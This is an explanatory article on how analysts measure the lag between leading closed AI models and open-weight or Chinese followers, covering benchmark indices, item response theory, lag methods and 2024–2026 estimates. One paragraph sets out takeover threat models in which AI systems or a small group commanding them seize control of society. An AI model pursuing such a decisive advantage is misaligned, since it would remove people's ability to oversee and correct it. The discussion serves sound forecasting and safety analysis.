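# Measured capability gaps between leading AI labs and their followers

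## What is meant by a gap between AI labs?

A capability gap between AI labs is the difference between what their best AI systems can do. Since 2023, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have produced most of the strongest general-purpose systems, and a larger group of developers in China, the United States and Europe has followed them. Research institutes and government bodies now try to measure the gap, either as a score gap, the difference in points between leader and follower on one scale on one date, or as a lag, the time between the leader first reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it.

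People also use "the gap" for several different comparisons, so a figure of four months means little unless the reader knows whose models are being compared.

### Models, weights and benchmarks

The systems compared here are large language models, programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and further training turns it into a usable assistant. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active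 at a time. Running a model of that size takes a server full of specialised chips.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and marks the GPT-5 figure "speculative". Epoch AI gives no figure for many closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

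More training compute tends to make a better model, but a gap in compute is a poor measure of a gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Yet that version of R1 scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score per model, while GPT-4 scores 126. Developers had learned a good deal in the two years between the two models. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also speculative. That is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150.

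A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has thousands of questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and Terminal-Bench has tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

Benchmark scores vary with who runs the test and the settings they choose. In Moonshot AI's own runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to Metro Libre. Amazon (2026) ran the same Kimi model on the benchmark and got 63.3%, and it quotes 65.2% for Opus 5.5 from an independent leaderboard. Kimi therefore trails by 0.7 points in the first comparison and 1.9 in the second. A gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

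### Open-weight and closed models

People can use a closed model only through the developer's app or through an interface (API) that lets other programs send requests to the model. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4 Pro, and that from 14 September its API would answer every request for V4 Pro with the newer V4.1 Flash. Outsiders would have lost access to V4 Pro if DeepSeek had not published its weights. Other companies can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it, sometimes for less than its maker charges.

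The same reasoning applies to misuse. A developer that keeps its weights can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all customers, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use. A developer that gives its weights away cannot control the copies, so it has to take precautions beforehand. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI cut hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights.

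An "open-weight" model is usually less open than "open-source" software, because its training data and methods may stay private and its licence may carry conditions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro also lets people use, alter and pass on the model, but a firm with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it may sell the model to others as a service. Both count as open-weight here because anyone can download the weights.

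### Fifteen models from GPT-4 to Amazon Ergo

The models below come up again and again in estimates of the gap.

| Model | Developer | Country | Release date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | 14 March 2023 | Closed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | 20 January 2025 | Open-weight |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | 7 August 2025 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | US | 24 November 2025 | Closed |
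| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | US | 5 February 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 2026, by September | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | Between April and September 2026 | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Between April and September 2026 | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | Between April and September 2026 | Open-weight |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | US | 1 September 2026 | Closed |
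| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | 3 September 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 23 October 2026 (API); 4 November 2026 (weights) | Open-weight |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | 9 November 2026 | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | 17 November 2026 | Closed |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | US | 1 December 2026 | Open-weight |

A model can have more than one plausible release date. Moonshot AI sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights, so dating the open-weight release by the October launch makes the open-weight field look twelve days faster than it was. Closed models released in stages raise a similar problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, whereas OpenAI dates the roll-out of GPT-6 to everyone in ChatGPT to 7 October. A difference of a few weeks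 matters somewhat because most published estimates of the lag are in single-digit months.

### Four comparisons that people confuse

Comparing open-weight with closed models shows how long a capability is available only through a company's interface before anyone can download a model that has it. This is the central number for people who worry about misuse, because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

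The Chinese–US gap compares developers by country, largely regardless of whether their models are open. It matters to governments that restrict chip exports or worry about their military position. If a Chinese company built the world's best model and kept it closed, Chinese developers would no longer trail US ones, but open models would still trail closed ones.

The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps so much with the gap between Chinese and US labs that journalists often treat them as one. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* divides language models into closed ones from frontier labs and "Chinese open-weight competitors", and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes a contest between China's open-weight models and the proprietary models of US firms. This is roughly accurate, since most of the strongest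 open-weight models are Chinese. The GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek series have led the open-weight models for much of 2025 and 2026.

There are exceptions in both directions. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only through an API. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the French company Mistral also publishes weights. For a long time, the shorthand remained largely accurate despite these Western models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 points, below the 146 of an open Qwen model released the month before.

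Amazon Ergo, an open-weight American model, is a more serious exception. Amazon tested it on software tasks from its own businesses, which it says it kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, compared with 58.6% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the other open-weight models tested, and 85.3% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Before Ergo, the open–closed gap and the Chinese–US gap, which many people treat as one, were both 26.7 points on this test. Ergo narrowed the open–closed gap to 19.9 points but left the Chinese–US gap unchanged.

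Amazon wrote and ran this test and has a product to sell, so the results should be read with caution. On the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, the same Amazon page puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Ergo, 77.9% to 74.2%. Kimi also beats every closed model listed there, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%, so DeepSWE shows no open–closed deficit. The measured gap can therefore depend on the choice of benchmark.

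Closed labs also trail one another, but the gaps look much smaller. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on its overall index in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The order depends on the test. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, though that comparison excludes nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable 5.2.

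The ranking of labs also changes quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, had already fallen behind Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index when OpenAI replaced it. A company can lead one month and follow the next, so "trailing closed lab" describes a position at a given date, not a fixed group of firms.

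All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Most measurements define the frontier as the best score that any publicly released model has reached by a given date, but developers have their models before the public does. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during pre-release testing, so the company was already using the new models while the public frontier was still an older one. Comparing released with unreleased models measures the size of that head start. This matters for every other gap, because a follower that catches up with the leader's public model may still be well behind the one the leader uses internally.

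Unreleased models include some from outside the United States and some that are not finished products awaiting launch. Even a developer that publishes its weights can hold a stronger model than the one it releases. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, reported that a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its cyber restrictions solved 90.5% of the problems on a hard hacking benchmark, while the public version solved 81%.

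### Why the distance matters

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems, or a small group that commands them, seize control of society. Some writers assume a unipolar field, in which one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. Its systems would then face no opposition of comparable strength, and its lead might grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete domination of the world. Others assume a multipolar field, in which many developers stay close together. Rivals might then restrain one another, but competition may push them to skimp on safety, and many of them would soon have dangerous abilities, so harm could come from any one of them or from all of them together. The two cases call for different precautions. If one developer is far ahead, the outcome depends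 mostly on who controls that company and its models. If many are close together, a safeguard that only the leader adopts protects people for about as long as the lag lasts.

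## How is a lag in months worked out?

Every lag calculation starts from a list of models with their release dates and scores, such as the one Epoch AI published in May 2026.

### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the ECI. Its lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least that high and its own release. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro, from October, both score lower, at 150.0 and 150.2. The first closed model to reach 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a lag of about five months.

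On 20 April the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with a score of 157.7, so Kimi K2.6 was about six points behind. That gap does not measure how many months behind it was.

A lag can be short even when the score gap is large. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In mid-June 2026 the best one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51 points, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60. If Claude Fable 5 had scored 55 or 90, the score gap would be different but the lag would still be 3.4 months, because the lag depends only on when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level.

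Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier was rising. The ECI frontier rose by about a point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by only three points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. An error of one point in a follower's score therefore shifts its lag by about a month at the recent pace and by almost five months at the earlier one.

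### How certain is the five-month figure?

Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Calculating the lag from each end of that interval gives very different results.

| Kimi K2.6's score | First closed model at that level | That model's release date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (bottom of interval) | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 151.6 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
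| 159.3 (top of interval) | None yet | None | 0 days |

On this reading, the lag could be anything from zero to about eight months. That range is too wide, because it treats the error in Kimi K2.6's score as unrelated to the errors in other models' scores. Models take many of the same tests, so changing the set of tests tends to move all their scores together. There is some sign of this in the intervals, which run from 3.2 points below the score to 7.7 above it for Kimi K2.6, and from 2.7 below to 7.7 above for GPT-5.4 Pro. If both scores are too low by a similar amount, the gap between the models barely changes.

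Epoch AI deals with this by comparing models in pairs. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full set, so that some scores appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates every model's ECI. It repeats this many times, a procedure called bootstrapping, and compares the open-weight and closed models within each redrawn set. If a draw happens to raise both models' ECIs, the shared increase cancels out.

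For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It treats the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the redrawn sets. This rule is generous, and the average lag for the period rises from four months to six when Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the frontier model's.

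The generous rule also tends to make the lag look shorter for models that few people have tested. Such a model has a wide spread of possible scores, so it will more easily beat a stronger rival in 5% of the draws. The strict rule avoids this, but a difference of a tenth of a point can then determine which closed model counts as the match.

### Threshold crossing

Some analysts set marks along a benchmark's scale, usually every five points, and measure the lag at each mark as the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same marks on 20 January 2025. The lag at those marks is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

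A follower's new model often passes several marks at once, and the lag can differ from mark to mark. On Epoch AI's index, o1-preview scores 136.0, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.9, and the full version of o1, which came out on 17 December 2024, scores 142.8. DeepSeek-R1 trailed by 130 days at a mark of 135, which closed models first reached with o1-preview, and by 34 days at a mark of 139, which they first reached with o1.

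The look-back used for Kimi K2.6 considers only the follower's top score, so it gives DeepSeek-R1 a lag of 34 days on this index. Threshold crossing tends to give a longer average because it also counts the lower scores that the new model passed in the same release, where open-weight developers had been behind for longer. Both calculations are correct, but they cover different ranges of scores.

### Looking back and looking forward

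On a chart of how the lag has changed over the years, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 could be plotted at January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was released, or at September 2024, when o1-preview was. A lag plotted at the follower's date is called backward-looking, and it shows how old the follower's level of capability was when the follower reached it. If the lag is plotted at the leader's date, it is forward-looking and shows how long followers took to reach the leader's level.

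Two ways of working out the lag can give very different results for the same model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released on 23 July 2024, 71 days behind the closed models. That estimate uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale across years, and 71 days is the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. But Llama 3.1 405B was also the first open-weight model on Epoch AI's index to pass GPT-4's score of 126.0, and GPT-4 had come out about 16 months earlier.

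Both figures are correct. The 71 days is how old the best open-weight capabilities were in July 2024, and the 16 months is how long GPT-4's abilities were available only through a company's interface, counting from March 2023. The figures differ so much because the best models improved little over that period. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.1, only three points more than GPT-4, but the leading labs had taken more than a year to gain those three points.

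People worried about misuse usually want to know the forward-looking lag of today's best model, which nobody can measure yet. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with 368 points, and no open-weight model had matched it. Anthropic had released it 24 days earlier, so its forward-looking lag was at least 24 days, with no known upper limit.

Leaving out such unfinished cases would bias the result. If analysts date each lag by the leader's release and keep only the cases in which a follower has caught up, the recent lags will all be short, because slower followers haven't caught up yet. The lag will then seem to shrink toward the present whether or not it does. Backward-looking lags avoid this problem, which is why analysts mostly publish those. But a reader who uses one as a forecast has to assume that followers will take about as long next time.

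### Turning test results into a single scale

All these calculations need one score per model. A percentage on a single test is a poor choice because the gap between two models can differ from test to test. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

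Item response theory (IRT) gets around this difference between tests by estimating how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Psychologists developed it for exams taken by people. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adapted it to compare American and Chinese models, with each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. In the version that CAISI chose, a model with ability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

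p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds about 73% of the time, and if two units higher, about 88%. CAISI starts from a grid showing which models solved which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. In the fit, CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks does not outweigh a smaller one. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter form of IRT, in which difficulty is the only number attached to each task, because it is simple and predicts well.

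IRT also helps with missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its hacking challenges and used the fitted IRT model to estimate a score for the full set.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty δ cancels, so the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker model's odds on every task.

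CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It rates GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds (3 to the power 2.3) of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of the time on one it solves 90% of the time, where few users would notice the difference.

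A factor of 12 in the odds on each task can become a smaller factor in a benchmark's average. On a test split evenly between the 10% tasks and the 90% tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%, which is less than a fourfold difference in the odds. CAISI's results look similar. On eight of its nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average implies between one and about five times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and on the ninth GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

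Each rating has an error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, or 10 to 16 times the odds. The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability is a larger worry. The two models tied at 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics contests but were far apart on its hacking challenges, so a single factor averages over subjects in which the real gap varies widely.

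### Why the lag grows between releases

Converting an Elo difference into months requires a record of when the leaders reached each level. That record can be a series of steps or a smooth line, and the choice affects the calculated lag.

Raschka's frontier moves in steps, staying flat until a closed model beats the record and then jumping. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days before. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's score and Claude Fable 5.1's release date were fixed and 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in between and left Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points behind the frontier, but it did not affect the lag.

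The lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops when a better follower model comes out. If a developer releases a model every 90 days and is always 64 days behind on release day, its lag reaches 154 days just before each new release and averages 109 days over the whole period. An analyst who uses release-day lags would report about two months, while one who averages over every day, as Epoch AI does, would report about three and a half.

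CAISI instead fits one straight trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between them, which is about eight months. A line usually gives a longer lag than steps. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 Pro's 150.2 (7 October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 (18 November). The stepped frontier didn't reach 151.6 until 18 November, which gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of 153 days. A straight line between those two models passes 151.6 around 25 October, which gives a lag of 177 days.

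The argument for steps is that customers could not buy a 151.6-point model in October 2025. A line comes closer to the underlying pace of improvement, because developers improve their models continuously but release the improvements in batches. A line is also less affected by one lucky result, but it can hide a real jump or slowdown in the most recent releases.

The choice between matching a single model and using trend lines cannot explain the largest disagreements. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it about eight months behind. CAISI found that DeepSeek's nearest match was GPT-5, then about eight months old, so matching to a single model gives much the same answer as the trend lines. Most of the difference must come from the tests, some of which CAISI keeps private.

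### Other sources of error

The measured lag depends on which benchmarks are used, even when all of them are public. In the earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by 6 months on GPQA Diamond and by 20 months on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Combining benchmarks into an index reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, level with Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to reach DeepSeek-V3's level was o1-preview, released 3.5 months before it. The longer figure is based on the Artificial Analysis index, which relies on today's hardest benchmarks. Old models score so low on these that their order is partly noise.

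Small differences in score can have the same effect under a strict rule. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.05 and GPT-4o scores 128.91, so GPT-4o does not count as a match. The first closed model that qualifies is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, which makes the lag 33 days instead of Raschka's 71. The 0.14-point difference that causes this change is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

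Models missing from the data can bias a lag in either direction. If the missing model is open-weight, the followers look too slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6, and CAISI considers it the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated, but Epoch AI's list gives it no ECI score. Epoch AI scores only models with enough results on public benchmarks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would have beaten Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 is somewhat too long. If the missing model is closed, the leaders may have reached a level earlier than the data show, which would make the measured lag too short. Careful users of threshold crossing discard a mark when they think an untested model would have reached it first, but that is a matter of judgement.

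Luck is more likely to lengthen the measured lag than to shorten it. The first model to reach a given score often got there partly by chance, and a developer whose models get more attempts will get more lucky scores. Closed models usually get more attempts. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 under at least six settings, which differ mainly in how long the model may think before answering, and Kimi K2.6 under one. If an analyst uses the best run on a single benchmark, closed models will tend to reach each score a little earlier than their ability warrants.

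Errors in running the models can also lengthen the measured lag, because an open-weight model scores lower when the company hosting it has set it up incorrectly. CAISI guarded against this by using DeepSeek's recommended settings and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, still tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI attributes this to its instructions to the models, the software around them and the limit on how much text they may process.

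Dates are also uncertain, which can change a lag by far more than the twelve days in question for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025 for OpenAI's o3. The first open-weight model on the index to pass o3's score was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The forward-looking lag is a little over nine months from o3's release, or thirteen from its publication.

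Developers have their own models for some time before they release them. This delay distorts a lag only if it differs between leaders and followers, because equal delays cancel out. If the leaders hold their models back longer, the lag comes out too short.

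## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model that Anthropic had released three months earlier, according to one broad index. Other 2026 estimates of the gap range from four to seven months, and an older one was a year. The estimates have changed partly because followers have caught up and partly because analysts have changed their methods.

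### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate that the best open model was on a par with closed models about a year older.

Eleven months later, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate used the ECI and covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open-weight score, then averaged the horizontal distance between them across all the scores at which it could compare the two. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

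Much of the nine-month drop in the estimated gap over those eleven months must come from the change of method, because the October average includes 2023 and 2024, the same years that produced the earlier estimate of a year. The newer method also treated a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

The gap also varies widely around the average. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

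Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because it had too few results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. It expected those models to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, then the top-scoring open-weight model. In the 2026 edition of the index, gpt-oss-120b scores slightly below R1, but an open Qwen model from July 2025 scores higher.

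For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI describes this as slightly larger than the October figure. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months lies well inside October's interval, and the October average is over score levels while the May average is over days.

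The four-month lag and the 8-point gap also do not match well. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Most of the mismatch probably comes from the generous rule for ties, since the strict rule gives six months. Epoch AI adds that four months may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed labs do not always release their best models.

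METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a person. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon. If that still held in 2026, a gap of 8 points would be 1.6 doublings, so the best closed model's time horizon would be about three times that of the best open-weight model, for example six hours instead of two.

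### Two measurements from September 2026

Mozilla based its comparison directly on METR's time horizons. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla's 15 September report estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models reached the same length about 4.4 months later. Mozilla also calculated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

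If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. They trail by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and gain about 0.26 doublings a month, while closed models gain about 0.18. But adding one strong model to the data can change a fitted growth rate considerably, and a small difference between two such rates is even less certain. Mozilla also has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

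Hardware data in the same report weaken Mozilla's case. The 4.4-month gap is between models running on hosted services, and few people who download the largest open-weight models have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. On Mozilla's hardware chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) scores 23 points below. Somebody with one machine has to wait longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year or less.

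For Epoch AI's other result from September 2026, Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham tested how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture, using 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 36 percentage points lower, a difference users would notice. With only three builds, the test is weak evidence of general ability, but it is a useful check on the broad indices because furniture assembly is far from the coding and mathematics on which developers compete most openly. In October, Epoch AI found a similar lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

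### The Progress Index on 3 December 2026

The most recent estimates use a scale that Artificial Analysis introduced in late October 2026. The company's better-known Intelligence Index averages a set of current tests, which it keeps replacing. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index in 2026, so scores from January and November measure different things.

The Progress Index is meant to solve this problem. Artificial Analysis describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that models released years apart can be compared. It uses item response theory, as CAISI does. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the index covers the main language models since November 2022 and that its design draws on Epoch AI's ECI. The two organisations' estimates are therefore less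 independent than they might appear.

Raschka used the Progress Index to work out how far behind several major open-weight models were when their weights came out.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days | Not given |
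| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2026, by August | 95 days | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

The leading open-weight model was 71 days behind in July 2024 and 64 days behind in November 2026, so the gap barely changed. These figures were measured on release days for a handful of strong models, so they leave out the long waits between releases. They also cover only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

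Amazon Ergo leads the American open-weight models with 323 points, 14 fewer than the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first closed model at Ergo's level was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, 177 days before Ergo. An organisation that won't use Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

Ergo did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software tasks, but the Progress Index is the better guide to general ability.

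American developers led the open-weight field with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but then lost ground. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it was 231 days behind o1, the first closed model to score as high on the ECI. Ergo's gap of 175 days is about two months shorter, but it was measured on a different index, which could account for the difference.

### A forecast that the gap would close by December

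In June 2026 several people were sharing a chart that showed the lag of open-weight models shrinking steadily toward zero. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculated the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index month by month. It had been falling since the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to the decline and extended it until it reached zero, around 3 December 2026.

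On 3 December, the day the gap was forecast to close, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. In mid-June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* had put the best open-weight model 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Closing that gap by 3 December would have required open-weight developers to make almost nine months of frontier progress in five and a half. They made about six, moving from the level of GPT-5.4, released in March, to that of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. That was slightly faster than the leaders but far too slow to catch them by December. The comparison is rough because the June figure comes from the Intelligence Index and the December one from the Progress Index.

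The downward slope was probably too steep to begin with, because the Intelligence Index tends to overstate the lag of older models such as DeepSeek-V3, which raises the start of the fitted line.

Dborin did not believe the forecast himself. He repeated the calculation on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis reports, and the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

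The 18 measures overlap, which weakens this evidence. Four of them are composite indices that Artificial Analysis builds from individual tests, and three of the tests (a mathematics contest, a customer-service simulation and Terminal-Bench) appear in two editions each. Even so, the flat average predicted the December results much better than the falling line did.

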